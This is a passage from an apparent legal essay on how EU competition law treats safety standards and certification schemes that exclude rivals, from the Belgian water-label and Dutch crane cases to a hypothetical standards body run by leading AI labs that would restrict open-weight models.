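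If the EU passed a law requiring steel cases, the five makers would not infringe Article 101 or 102 by obeying it, however much they gained. The newcomer would have to challenge the law itself or persuade legislators to change it. But if the law required only "adequate fire protection" and the five makers agreed among themselves that this meant steel, Article 101 would apply because they had made that choice. Competition law therefore constrains companies more when a law leaves the details to industry than when it sets them out. Conduct that complies with another law may still break Article 102.

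Lobbying for a law is generally lawful too, even if firms do it to harm a competitor, because the legislature decides whether to adopt the law. In the United States, the Supreme Court protected such lobbying in 1961, after railways had campaigned for laws that hurt truckers. The EU courts have not set out such a broad immunity, so the European limit is less precise.

Some conduct around lobbying remains risky. The Commission regards misleading public authorities, or misusing regulatory procedures to keep competitors out, as a strong indication of abuse by a dominant firm (paragraph 72 of the Article 102 guidelines). Its main precedent concerned misleading statements to patent offices. Telling a legislature that a danger is serious when experts disagree about it is very different from that conduct, but submitting false test results on a competitor's product to a safety regulator would be much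 more similar.

Competitors who lobby together can also breach competition law through the information they share. The text in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea gives the example of firms that meet regularly because they expect stricter environmental rules (paragraph 415). They may share historical information about their existing products to reach a common position on future legislation. If they discuss products in development, they risk reaching an understanding that none of them will do better than the law requires, which would be a restriction by object.

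In *Van Eycke* (1988), the Court of Justice held that a member state must not require or encourage agreements that break Article 101, strengthen their effects, or hand over its own responsibility for economic decisions to private firms. If a member state simply gave legal force to the five makers' agreement, the newcomer might have a case against the state. The duty does not bind governments outside the EU, so it can't be used to challenge a law passed in California.

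A law that firms lobbied for may still contribute to a later finding that one of them is dominant. The Commission treats licensing and authorisation requirements as barriers to entry when it decides whether a firm is dominant (paragraph 30 of the Article 102 guidelines). If the steel-case law drove out enough small makers, the largest remaining maker might become dominant without having broken any rule. Article 102 would then apply to the next standard it wrote.

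## How have past cases treated safety rules that shut rivals out?

European authorities and courts have dealt with real cases like the hypothetical steel-case rule for batteries, in which labels, certificates and approval powers kept competitors out. The rule-makers often had a genuine safety or quality aim, but they lost most of these disputes, usually because the part of the rule that excluded competitors did little for safety. In the older cases, the same treaty provisions had different article numbers.

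### A safety label that some sellers could not get

Belgian law made water suppliers criminally liable for the quality of drinking water, so they had good reason to check washing machines and dishwashers, which can let dirty water flow back into the pipes. Inspectors first checked machines in people's homes, and later the suppliers' association, ANSEAU, published a list of approved models. In December 1978 ANSEAU agreed with appliance manufacturers and importers to replace the list with a label. The CEG, an electrical trade body, would distribute the labels only to manufacturers and the sole importers they had appointed for Belgium.

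This shut out parallel importers, who bought the same brands directly in other countries, even though their machines could be identical to labelled ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 December 1981* (1982), a label cost at most 6 Belgian francs. Without one, an importer had to have each machine inspected separately for about 10,000 francs, or some 240 ECU (the euro's predecessor). When a shop that imported Indesit machines from Italy asked the CEG for labels, the CEG sent the request to Indesit's Belgian company so that the company could defend itself against the importer. ANSEAU also warned an Antwerp dealer that some of its machines did not meet the safety requirements, although about half of those machines were on ANSEAU's list of approved models.

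The Commission found an infringement, and the signatories challenged its decision in *IAZ*. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 8 November 1983* (1983) confirmed that the agreement's purpose was to restrict competition, even though it also aimed to protect public health. The judges relied on the terms of the agreement, the way the parties applied it, and minutes in which the CEG called it a "weapon" against parallel imports. Not every signatory had to share that intention. The signatories had about 90% of the market, so the agreement also had a restrictive effect.

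The Commission accepted that the agreement might protect the water supply, but found that this did not require reserving the labels for sole importers. It left the safety requirements in place and ordered ANSEAU to supply labels directly to other importers on equal terms.

The Commission held ANSEAU chiefly responsible, although ANSEAU probably cared more about clean water than about who sold washing machines. Three months before the signing, ANSEAU's own legal experts had pointed out that the agreement would cover only 90% of machines and suggested making labels available for the rest. ANSEAU never did so, which the Commission considered gross negligence. The Commission did not fine the firms that joined after the signing, since they had practically no choice.

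### A certificate that recognised no equivalent

In the Dutch crane-hire trade, customers often order a mobile crane the evening before they need it, so a firm with no crane near the site hires one from a competitor. In 1985 crane firms and their clients set up a foundation, SCK, to certify well-run firms. From January 1991 SCK prohibited certified firms from hiring cranes from uncertified firms. It argued that a client who chose a certified firm should not end up with a crane from an uncertified one.

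Eleven firms complained to the European Commission, which found an infringement. SCK, the certification body, and FNK, the crane firms' trade association, challenged the decision in court. The Court of First Instance's judgment in *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997) depended on whether the certification system was open to everyone and whether it accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems.

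SCK's system was not fully open. Until 1992, certification cost FNK members about a third of what it cost other firms, and only firms established in the Netherlands could join FNK. SCK said the discount was payment for secretarial work FNK did for it, but the judges looked at the effect on foreign firms. Until October 1993, certified firms also had to use FNK's standard contract terms, which foreign firms had not helped write.

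SCK also did not accept equivalent guarantees. A public inspection body already checked cranes for safety, but SCK did not accept its approval as sufficient. SCK offered to recognise comparable private certificates, but the Commission found that none existed in the Netherlands or neighbouring countries. The judges concluded that an interest in quality could not justify a ban on hiring from firms that offered equivalent guarantees. Such a ban protected certified firms from competition.

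SCK also argued that its certificate would lose credibility without the hiring ban. The judges replied that a clause does not become lawful because an unlawful system needs it. This reasoning is hard on a certifier with honest motives, but without it any group could justify an exclusionary clause by creating a certificate that depends on it. SCK also did not need to dominate the market to break the law, as its certified firms had about 37% of it.

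SCK could still have obtained an exemption by proving that the ban's benefits outweighed its harm. It said its checks were stricter than the state's, but it had told the Commission that its requirements largely repeated Dutch law, and it could not explain how the additional ones made cranes safer. Its lawyer conceded that, before the ban, no client had complained about certified firms using uncertified cranes. The judges added that enforcing safety law is in principle a task for public authorities, unless they delegate it. SCK's official accreditation under a European standard for certifiers did not make the ban lawful.

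In 1996, while the case was pending, SCK and the Commission agreed on a milder clause. Certified firms could use cranes that another qualified body had certified under clearly equivalent criteria, or any crane if written evidence showed that the client did not care about certification. Clients who wanted a certified crane would still get one, and uncertified firms would not be cut off from other clients.

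The Commission fined SCK 300,000 ECU for the hiring ban and FNK 11.5m ECU for a separate system of recommended prices. A small fine may not deter a large firm, and a court order to stop can matter more. A Dutch court suspended the ban less than a month after the firms complained to the Commission. An appeal court let SCK bring it back in July 1992, and SCK suspended it again in late 1993 after further rulings. The Commission took almost four years to reach its final decision, and a small firm might have closed by then without a court order against the ban.

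### Technical rules written by a closed group

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Without a society's certificate, a shipowner has trouble getting insurance or entering ports. The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members classed more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. According to European Sources Online, the European Commission was concerned that IACS might have kept smaller societies from becoming members, joining its working groups and seeing its technical background documents, which would have made it harder for them to enter the market and grow. IACS always maintained that its members cooperated for the sake of maritime safety, according to Agence Europe (2009).

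No court ruled on that argument, because IACS settled. Under Regulation 1/2003, firms can offer commitments that answer the Commission's concerns. The Commission asks other firms for comments and can then make the commitments binding without deciding whether anyone broke the law. If the firms break the commitments, it can fine them without proving the original infringement. The Commission sent IACS its preliminary assessment in May 2009 and accepted the commitments on 14 October.

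The commitments, which IACS set out in IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, changed four things:

- **Membership.** IACS adopted published criteria and an independent board to hear appeals. Some criteria depended on a society's size. For example, it needed enough technical staff for the number of ships it classed.
- **Audits.** Independent bodies took over the auditing of quality systems, and societies outside IACS could order the same audit.
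- **Technical work.** An outside society could join a working group if it asked within a month of a new project's publication. It received the same information as members and the same opportunities to speak.
- **Documents.** IACS published its technical resolutions and background papers when its members received them, and let outsiders use them without paying royalties.

The audit commitment probably did most to limit the power of membership, because a society could now prove its quality without joining IACS. The right to take part let outsiders argue for a change, and the chair had to summarise their views, but only IACS members decided which recommendations to put forward for adoption. Outside societies also had to pay their own staff's costs and a proportionate share of the group's expenses.

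Some of the membership criteria would still have kept newcomers out. Applicants needed "extensive documented experience" in assessing how ships are designed and built, which a new society cannot have. Members also had to contribute to IACS on an equal financial basis, a heavier burden for a small society if this meant equal sums. The decision therefore opened the market to established societies outside IACS. Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, described its effect more broadly, saying that it "opens up the ship classification market", as Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification* reported.

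The Commission had been more lenient towards a closed group in *X/Open Group* (1986), a case about compatibility rather than safety. Several large computer manufacturers, including Bull, Olivetti and Siemens, were choosing common interfaces for the Unix operating system so that programs written for one company's computers would run on another's. Members decided by majority vote whom to admit. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because outsiders could not influence the choice of interfaces and members could start work on them sooner.

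The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until November 1990, reasoning that customers would have more software to choose from and could change suppliers more easily, that a much larger group would have been harder to run, and that the members intended to publish the results widely and quickly. The exemption came with conditions and obligations, including regular reports on applicants the group refused, according to the European Commission's *Decisions Art. 81/82 (ex 85/86)* (2000). Publication was useful to outsiders because any competent manufacturer could build a computer with the published interfaces. It would have been much less useful if the group had chosen interfaces that only its own machines could support.

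### Rule-makers that approve their own competitors

The conflict of interest is greater when a competitor decides whether others may enter the market. Most European judgments on this issue are about sport, where federations write the rules, approve events and sell events of their own.

*MOTOE* (2008) concerned a Greek association, MOTOE, that wanted to organise motorcycle races. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that organised races itself and earned money from sponsorship and advertising. ELPA never gave its consent, and MOTOE sued the Greek state. The Court of Justice held that the state could not give such a power to a competitor without limits, obligations and independent review, even though a motorsport body may well be the best judge of whether a race is safe. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had refused unfairly, because the law itself created the risk of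 abuse. Competition law rarely applies to exclusion caused by legislation, but *MOTOE* shows that it can when the legislation gives one competitor power over another.

The Court applied similar reasoning to private rules in two judgments of 21 December 2023. The International Skating Union (ISU) could ban skaters, at one time for life, if they took part in events it had not approved. A Korean company that wanted to hold a speed-skating event in Dubai had trouble finding skaters willing to risk a ban. The ISU said it was protecting the sport's integrity, including from betting. In *European Superleague*, the football bodies FIFA and UEFA claimed the power to approve new competitions between clubs and to punish clubs and players who joined unapproved ones. Both bodies also made money from their own competitions.

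The Court accepted that a federation may require approval for new events, since a sport needs common rules. But a federation that also competes must apply criteria that are clear, objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance, and its penalties must be proportionate. Without such limits, its approval power restricts competition by object and, if the federation is dominant, is also an abuse. The Court did not require football to accept the Super League. A Madrid court ruled in May 2024 that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominance, but it did not approve the Super League project either.

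Before these judgments, rule-makers could hope to rely on a public-interest justification that the Court had created in *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar had prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, so clients could not get both services from one firm. The Court held that the ban did not infringe Article 101, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006) the Court applied the same approach to anti-doping rules, which two long-distance swimmers had challenged after failing a drug test. The rules could end an athlete's career, but the swimmers had not shown that the rules went further than fair sport required.

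To rely on *Wouters*, a rule-maker needs a legitimate aim in the public interest. The rule must be genuinely necessary for that aim and restrict competition no more than necessary, and in particular it must not eliminate all competition. A rule that passes does not infringe Article 101(1), so the rule-maker does not need to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). This could matter a lot for standards that mainly protect bystanders, whose safety is in the public interest but harder to count under Article 101(3).

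A public-interest aim does not justify a rule that does little to achieve it. In *API* (2014), Italian law let a body made up mainly of industry representatives set minimum costs for road haulage, below which prices could not fall. The government argued that hauliers who charged too little would neglect safety. The Court agreed that road safety was a legitimate aim but rejected the price floor. Italy had not shown how it made roads safer, and existing rules on driving hours and rest breaks addressed the danger more directly.

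The 2023 judgments narrowed the justification further by ruling it out for restrictions by object and for conduct that by its very nature abuses a dominant position. The Court repeated the limit for restrictions by object in October 2024, in a case about football transfers. Bodies that set such rules must instead rely on Article 101(3) or, if they are dominant, objective justification, and both require far more than evidence of a worthy aim. *Wouters* therefore now mainly protects rules that restrict competition as a side effect, such as a ban on doping, and offers little protection to a group that gives itself unlimited power to approve competitors.

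### Dominant firms that cite safety or security

A single dominant firm can also use safety as a reason to keep competitors away from its product. Hilti, which made nail guns for the building trade, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, saying those nails were dangerous. In *Hilti* (1991), the Court of First Instance noted that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court said it was not a dominant firm's role to act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous. The judges in the crane case cited this ruling when they rejected SCK's claim that it enforced the law better than the state.

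*Hilti* is a weaker guide where no public authority has the knowledge or power to act. It is also a weaker guide to disputes over access to a dominant firm's own systems, because it concerned a product that other companies sold. An outside product used in the firm's systems may cause damage that the firm has to repair.

The Court of Justice considered access of that kind in *Alphabet and Others* (February 2025), usually called the Android Auto case. The energy company Enel had an app that helped drivers find and book charging points for electric cars. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, citing security and the work of creating a template for such apps. The Italian competition authority fined Google €102m, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how to apply Article 102.

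The Court held that refusing Enel's app access to Android Auto could be an abuse even if the app could succeed without it. It rejected Google's argument that Enel had to show that Android Auto was indispensable to its business, because Google had not developed the platform solely for its own use and had opened it to other companies' apps.

The Court did accept that a dominant firm may refuse access if granting it would endanger the platform's integrity or security, or would be technically impossible. The lack of a template does not by itself justify a refusal. If the firm can create one, it must do so within a reasonable time, and may ask for an appropriate financial contribution. A general reference to security is therefore unlikely to be enough. The firm has to identify what could go wrong, and if it can solve the problem with some engineering work, the remaining dispute is about how long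 that work should take and how much the firm may charge for it.

### A complaint that failed for lack of evidence

None of this helps a competitor that cannot prove its case. EMC Development, a Swedish company, had a method for producing what it called energetically modified cement. In April 2000 the European standards body CEN adopted a cement standard, and products that met it could carry the CE mark, which let them be sold throughout the EU. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2010), the standard favored a high share of Portland cement, while EMC's product combined ordinary Portland cement with other materials. EMC complained that Portland cement producers had formed a cartel and used CEN and their trade association, Cembureau, to keep competitors out.

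The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005 and the General Court dismissed EMC's challenge in 2010. The Court of Justice's *EMC Development AB v European Commission* (2011) dismissed the appeal, nine years after the Commission had registered the complaint. Important evidence was missing at each step of EMC's argument:

- **Collusion.** EMC had not proved that Cembureau and the chairman of the drafting committee worked together to make the standard fit Portland cement and exclude other products.
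- **A closed procedure.** EMC had not shown that the drafting was secretive or discriminatory. It pointed out that the Commission had not disclosed some documents, but that did not prove that CEN had been secretive.
- **Compulsion.** The standard was formally voluntary, and EMC had not established that buyers treated it as compulsory in practice.
- **Harm.** EMC had no evidence that the market changed after CEN adopted the standard. Buyers might have preferred Portland cement anyway.

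Sales figures from before and after April 2000 would have addressed the last of these gaps, and statements from builders who refused cement without the CE mark would have helped show compulsion. Evidence of collusion is much harder for an outsider to get. EMC argued that secret agreements leave few documents, so the judges should give more weight to its inferences. The Court of Justice rejected this because EMC had not specified which inferences it meant. It also found that EU law contains no presumption that harmonised standards, which official bodies write at the Commission's request, generally break competition law.

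EMC told the General Court that CEN had not invited it to comment and had no procedure for it to take part. These might have been its best points, but EMC raised them too late for the judges to consider. The judges also declined to examine whether the standard broke EU law on construction products, because that question was outside the scope of a competition complaint. That law required standards to describe a product's performance instead of its composition, as far as practicable.

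The judges reviewed only whether the Commission had examined the complaint carefully and avoided obvious errors, so the outcome does not show that the cement standard was fair. EMC itself could not make the cement producers hand over their files.

### What hidden control looked like in two American cases

EMC's theory was plausible because American companies had done much the same thing. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a company wanted the main US electrical safety code to permit plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A panel of experts approved the proposal, which then went to a vote at the annual meeting of the association that publishes the code. Steel-pipe producers and their allies had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The meeting rejected it by 394 votes to 390.

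The steel producers argued that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, which was a legitimate concern. They also argued that their campaign was lobbying, since many states routinely turn the code into law. The US Supreme Court held that the lobbying argument did not protect them, because they had influenced a private body in which firms with a commercial interest could vote. The association's formally open procedure had allowed them to pack the meeting.

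In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the company Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran too low. A vice-president of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler code. He helped draft both a question to the committee about devices with such a delay and the reply, which suggested that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers.

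The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable, although it had gained nothing, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The judges reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to police their volunteers. Good intentions did not excuse the society for letting competitors use its name, just as they had not excused the Belgian water suppliers. The plaintiffs could obtain internal documents through the American courts, which is much harder for a company that complains to the European Commission.

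### Why some rules survived

How serious the danger was does not explain which rules were allowed. The label and the hiring ban were both rejected, even though contaminated drinking water and crane accidents can kill people. The computer interfaces, which had nothing to do with safety, received an exemption.

Whether an excluded firm had another way to qualify better explains the outcomes. Outsiders could use X/Open's interfaces once the group published them. A producer whose cement differed significantly from the standard could, in principle, apply for a separate European technical approval that also led to the CE mark. But a parallel importer in Belgium could qualify only by paying for inspections that cost more than the sale was worth, and an uncertified Dutch crane firm could not use its public inspection certificate to get around the hiring ban.

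It also mattered who decided, and whether anyone could review the decision. The CEG, ELPA and the skating union each made the final decisions about firms that competed with them or their members. Nineteen national standards bodies adopted the cement standard. Such bodies can still be wrong or influenced by industry, but a complainant has to prove that influence, and EMC could not.

The remedies show that competition and safety seldom conflicted directly. ANSEAU kept its technical requirements, SCK its certificate and IACS its rules for ships, but each had to let more firms show that they met an adequate standard. No public authority ordered any of them to accept a less safe product, so these cases are a limited guide to how the law weighs lives against lower prices.

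None of the European judgments decided whether competitors may agree on a standard that is open to every firm on equal terms, but that only large firms can afford to meet. The parallel importers, crane firms and smaller classification societies objected that they could not get approval, or could get it only on worse terms than their competitors.

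## How would EU law judge a standard written by leading AI labs?

Suppose that three labs, which all sell closed models, make 80% of the sales in an EU market for access to general-purpose AI models. They set up a standards body with several large cloud companies. Its certificate is formally optional, but banks, hospitals and governments won't buy a model without it. The labs and the body are hypothetical, though three real labs are planning a body of their own. The rules contain five clauses:

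- Only the three founding labs vote.
- Only members may see the specification of the safety tests.
- Every certified developer must be able to revoke access to a model after release.
- Certification requires a €10m audit every year, and the body accepts no equivalent.
- Member cloud companies host only certified models.

The labs would probably dispute the 80% figure, because customers can run open-weight models on their own servers, which may earn the developers nothing and so barely appear in sales figures. If open models had 4% of spending but 19% of tokens, as they do among US enterprises, the three labs' 80% share of spending would correspond to about 68% of tokens, which is still more than enough for a standard to affect the market.

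No European competition authority appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation between AI labs, so any verdict on these clauses is a prediction. In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU could not grant one, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU does have a general safe harbour for open, transparent and voluntary standards on any subject, but these five clauses would not qualify for it. Constantin overlooks this safe harbour when claiming that the only soft one for competitors' standards covers sustainability.

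The labs could ask the European Commission for an informal guidance letter, which it can give on novel questions. But the Commission might be hard to persuade. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Only founders vote

The voting clause would probably be a restriction of competition by effect. Many lawful organisations limit who can vote, so the clause is not harmful by its nature. But it keeps every other developer from influencing a standard that customers treat as compulsory. In the X/Open and ship classification cases, the Commission tolerated closed votes because outsiders would get the results quickly or could take part in the technical work. The outcome therefore depends on whether other developers can argue their case before the founders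 choose the tests.

The labs' best defence under Article 101(3) is that letting only the founders vote allows the body to move quickly. They would have to show that extra voters would cause long delays, which is harder than showing that extra participants would, since giving all smaller developers one shared representative with a vote would add only one person to the meeting. A founders-only voting rule would probably be lawful if it expired after a year and required consultation before each major decision, but a permanent rule probably would not be, because the body doesn't need one to get started quickly.

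### Only members see the tests

Hiding the test specification would also restrict competition by effect. Developers cannot prepare for a test if they cannot find out what it measures, and the European Commission's guidelines treat a standard that outsiders cannot see as likely to shut them out. The guidelines also cite X/Open's willingness to publish its results as quickly as possible as essential to its exemption.

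The labs would reply that test questions about biological weapons are dangerous and that developers could train their models on any that leaked. Both concerns are real, but the clause does little to prevent such training, because the members' own models have to pass the test and the members have as much reason as anyone to train on the questions. An independent tester could keep the questions from every developer and publish the subjects, the pass mark and the procedure.

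The clause would therefore probably fail the indispensability condition. The labs would have a stronger case if the body kept only the hazardous details secret and showed them to vetted staff from any developer that needed them. If the labs exchanged release dates or prices while designing the tests, that exchange could be a restriction by object even if the tests were fair.

### Every developer must be able to revoke access

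The revocation clause excludes every open-weight model, including harmless ones, because a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. The clause also has a real safety aim, because tests before release miss some dangers and a lab that can switch off its model can limit the damage from them.

Whether the clause is a restriction by object would depend mainly on why the labs adopted it. Authorities have no experience showing that such clauses usually harm competition, so the wording alone would probably not be enough to make it one. That would change if meeting minutes described the clause as a way to stop cheap Chinese models, or if the clause exempted the founders' own open-weight releases. In the *Pre-insulated pipes* case, which the European Commission cites in its guidelines, a cartel of heating-pipe producers used standards to delay technology that would have lowered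 prices.

Without such evidence, the clause would be a restriction by effect. Open-weight models are close substitutes for all but the newest closed ones and usually cost less, so customers would lose a real alternative.

The closest guidance is the Commission's example of a safety standard that a newcomer's equally good product cannot meet. But an open-weight model is not equivalent on safety, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released. The labs therefore have a justification that the firms in the Commission's example lacked, and the outcome would depend on whether it is strong enough to justify excluding every open model.

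The clause prevents harm only if the prospect of losing business for lack of certification persuades developers not to publish their weights. Developers can still publish without certification, and attackers can still download the weights. In *API*, the Court of Justice rejected Italy's minimum haulage prices because Italy had not shown how they made roads safer. The labs would likewise need to show how the clause improves safety.

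As an illustration, suppose the clause makes European customers move 400 trillion tokens a year from open to closed models, at an extra €0.50 per million tokens. This costs them

400 million × €0.50 = €200m a year.

Suppose also that open-weight models create a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cause €15bn of damage, which is an expected loss of €150m a year. If the clause deterred half of the dangerous releases, it would save €75m, much less than it costs. But if it covered only the models that could help with such an attack, and those models handled a tenth of the tokens, it would cost €20m and still save about €75m.

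Some victims of an attack on banks and hospitals would not be AI customers, and it is uncertain how far Article 101(3) counts benefits to non-customers. The labs still have a better argument than the battery makers in the earlier example, because such an attack would hit many of the organisations that buy AI models.

In the United States, the labs might not be able to defend the standard on safety grounds at all. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to letting agencies offset harm to competition with other benefits, and thought a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers arguably forbids it. Article 101(3) leaves more room for safety if the labs can present it as a better product or technical progress.

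A less exclusionary standard might be enough. The body could require revocation only for models with a severe and newly available dangerous ability. For a danger that defenders can fix, such as a software flaw, it could require a few months of API access before the developer publishes the weights. For very large models, it could require hosting companies to be able to stop serving a model. Or it could certify open models with a clear statement that nobody can recall them, which would inform the customer but not protect anyone else. The crane certifier SCK did something similar when it eventually let clients choose uncertified cranes.

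Another alternative is to let victims sue after harm occurs. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, doubts that enforcement after the event is enough, arguing that if it were, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings and electrical products. This argument supports having a standard, but not one that treats every open model alike.

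The AI Act also weakens the case for a clause excluding all open-weight models, because it lets developers publish the weights of models with systemic risk if they meet their safety duties. A private standard can be stricter than the law, but the labs would have to explain why they needed a total exclusion when legislators with the same aim did not impose one.

**What proof of danger the labs would need.** The labs would have to support their defence with convincing arguments and evidence, but the Court of Justice accepted in *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009) that a benefit can be sufficiently likely without being certain. They would probably have to show four things about the models they wanted to exclude:

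- In tests without safeguards, the models gave substantial help with severe harm.
- No model that people could already download gave the same help.
- Developers often discover such dangers only after release, and early enough for revocation to make a difference.
- Delay, filtered training data and controls at hosting companies would leave much more of the danger in place.

The third point is easy to overlook. If a test finds a danger before release, the developer can hold the model back, so revocation helps only with dangers the tests miss. A lab that had to withdraw or restrict three of its last thirty models after release would have much better evidence than one relying on experts' general warnings. The labs would struggle with the first point, at least on cybersecurity, for a model like Kimi K3, whose hacking abilities the British and American institutes found to be well below those of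 other frontier models.

The precautionary principle lets public authorities act to protect people before scientists have fully established a risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance let the EU ban an antibiotic in animal feed on this basis, though it required more than a purely hypothetical danger. Competitors that profit from a ban are unlikely to get the same freedom.

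The blanket clause would probably be unlawful, because it excludes far more models than its aim requires. A clause limited to models that met all four points would probably qualify for exemption. The outcome is hardest to predict when the danger is extreme but the evidence for it is weak, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps start a pandemic. The guidelines have no method for weighing a small chance of mass deaths against a certain but modest loss of choice.

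### A €10m audit with no equivalent

The audit clause would restrict competition by effect, mainly because the body accepts no equivalent audit. The €10m bill alone is an uncertain basis for a case, but the refusal to accept equivalents is a firmer objection, because SCK lost the crane case for refusing to recognise equivalent guarantees. This body would refuse even an audit that another qualified firm had carried out for a regulator.

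The labs' best defence is that cheap audits miss dangerous abilities and that a new auditor has to recover its start-up costs. The Commission accepts temporary exclusivity for that reason, but expects the fee to be proportionate to the cost of the tests. Suppose an audit costs €2m to carry out and the auditor spent €40m on equipment. If it carries out 20 audits a year and recovers the €40m over four years, it needs to add

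€40m ÷ (20 × 4) = €0.5m

to each bill. That justifies a fee of about €2.5m. The other €7.5m would look like a charge for entering the market.

The clause would probably fail as written. If the body accepted equivalent audits and charged only what its own audits cost, the clause would probably be lawful, even if a thorough audit still cost €10m and some small developers had to close. Those developers might have a better argument under Article 102, which can protect less efficient competitors, if the three labs were collectively dominant.

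### Cloud companies host only certified models

The hosting clause would probably be a restriction by object, because the cloud companies would be agreeing not to serve a group of developers whether or not those developers' models were dangerous. This closely resembles the Commission's example of manufacturers who press other firms not to sell non-compliant products. SCK's ban on hiring uncertified cranes is the closest precedent.

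The clause would also affect customers who did not want a certificate. A company happy to use an uncertified open model would have to buy its own servers or find a host outside the group. The revocation clause would prevent any open-weight model from getting a certificate, so the two clauses together would keep all open-weight models off the members' clouds.

This result requires an agreement between the companies. A cloud company that decided alone to refuse uncertified models would not infringe Article 101, and Article 102 would apply only if the company were dominant. Regulators are already worried about access to hosting. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that American and European authorities are looking at Nvidia's $12.93bn deal to buy Hugging Face, including its promise to keep the platform open to other companies' chips. Hugging Face earns only about $150m a year, so the deal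 would normally fall below the EU's thresholds for merger review. Digital Watch's *EU competition regulators expand scrutiny across the entire AI ecosystem* reports that the Commission is also examining the cloud infrastructure behind AI.

The labs' best defence is that large open models need data centres, so hosting companies are among the few parties that can still control them. This is a good argument for an agreement to stop hosting a model after an independent authority has found it dangerous, but it does not justify refusing every model whose developer has not paid for an audit. The Commission considers that making a standard compulsory for an industry is in principle not indispensable, so the clause would almost certainly fail. The public-interest defence from *Wouters* is not available for restrictions by object.

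An authority would also consider the five clauses together. If the founders controlled the votes, hid the tests and cut off hosting, it might treat the revocation clause as part of a plan to exclude competitors. The revocation clause could then also be a restriction by object, although it probably would not be one in an otherwise open standard.

### How different facts change the verdicts

| Clause | As written | Voluntary, and customers ignore it | Competing standard widely used | Only models above a capability threshold | Public authority writes the rule |
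|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | Effect; lawful only if temporary, with consultation | No restriction | Probably lawful | Little change | Article 101 does not apply |
| Secret tests | Effect; unlawful | No restriction | Probably lawful | Little change | Article 101 does not apply |
| Revocation | Effect; probably unlawful | No restriction | Lawful if the other standard accepts open weights | Probably lawful if the threshold reflects added danger | Article 101 does not apply |
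| Audit | Effect; probably unlawful | No restriction | Probably lawful | Still needs to accept equivalents | Article 101 does not apply |
| Hosting | Object; unlawful | Unlawful if hosts are still bound | Unlawful | Uncertain | Article 101 does not apply |

If customers ignored the certificate, a developer could do without it and most of the harm would disappear. A complainant would then be in the same position as EMC, which could not show that buyers treated the cement standard as compulsory. The hosting clause, however, binds the cloud companies whatever customers think, so it would become harmless only if those companies were free to ignore it too.

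A competing standard helps the labs' legal case only if it is a real alternative for the excluded developer. If half of all customers accepted a second certificate that open-weight models could obtain, the revocation clause would look like one of two approaches customers could choose between. But if the second standard also required revocation, open-weight developers would be no better off.

A capability threshold makes the biggest difference to the revocation clause, because it ties the exclusion more closely to the danger. It makes less difference to the voting clause, which may become more important because whoever votes on the threshold decides which competitors the standard covers. A hosting ban limited to dangerous models would be much easier to defend than the original, but it would still be an agreement between competitors about whom to serve. The labs would face less legal risk if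 an independent authority decided which models were dangerous.

If legislators wrote all five clauses into law, the labs could obey them without infringing Article 101. A developer could then challenge the law as disproportionate, but companies normally have only two months to challenge an EU measure directly in the EU courts, and they often lack standing. The developer could instead challenge the measure in a national court and ask that court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. A law that put the three labs in charge of approving competitors might also fail for the same reason as the Greek motorcycling law in *MOTOE*.

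Official encouragement does much less than a law to relieve companies of responsibility for what they agree. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). If the labs agreed on a hosting ban after such a meeting, they would still be responsible for it, because nobody had required them to agree.

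### What an excluded developer could do

Mistral and others have accused American labs of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). To win a case, a developer would need evidence of an agreement. It would also need evidence of the effects of each clause it challenged, except perhaps the hosting ban.

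A developer can complain to the Commission, which can search offices and demand internal documents. Filing a complaint costs little, but the developer must show that the clause harms its interests and supply the facts and documents it can reasonably obtain. The Commission aims to tell complainants within four months whether it intends to investigate, and it can decline a case it does not consider a priority. The crane firms waited almost four years for a final decision, and EMC waited about three years for a rejection.

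A start-up could complain to its national competition authority, which applies the same treaty articles and may give a local company more attention. But the Commission is usually better placed to handle conduct that affects more than three member states, as an AI standard probably would. If the Commission opens its own case, the national authorities have to stop theirs.

A developer can ask the Commission for **interim measures**, which can suspend a clause before a final decision if there appears to be an infringement and the case is urgent. The developer has to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so its own likely bankruptcy may not be enough. The Commission rarely uses this power. In October 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend exclusivity terms less than four months after opening the case, its first such order in 18 years.

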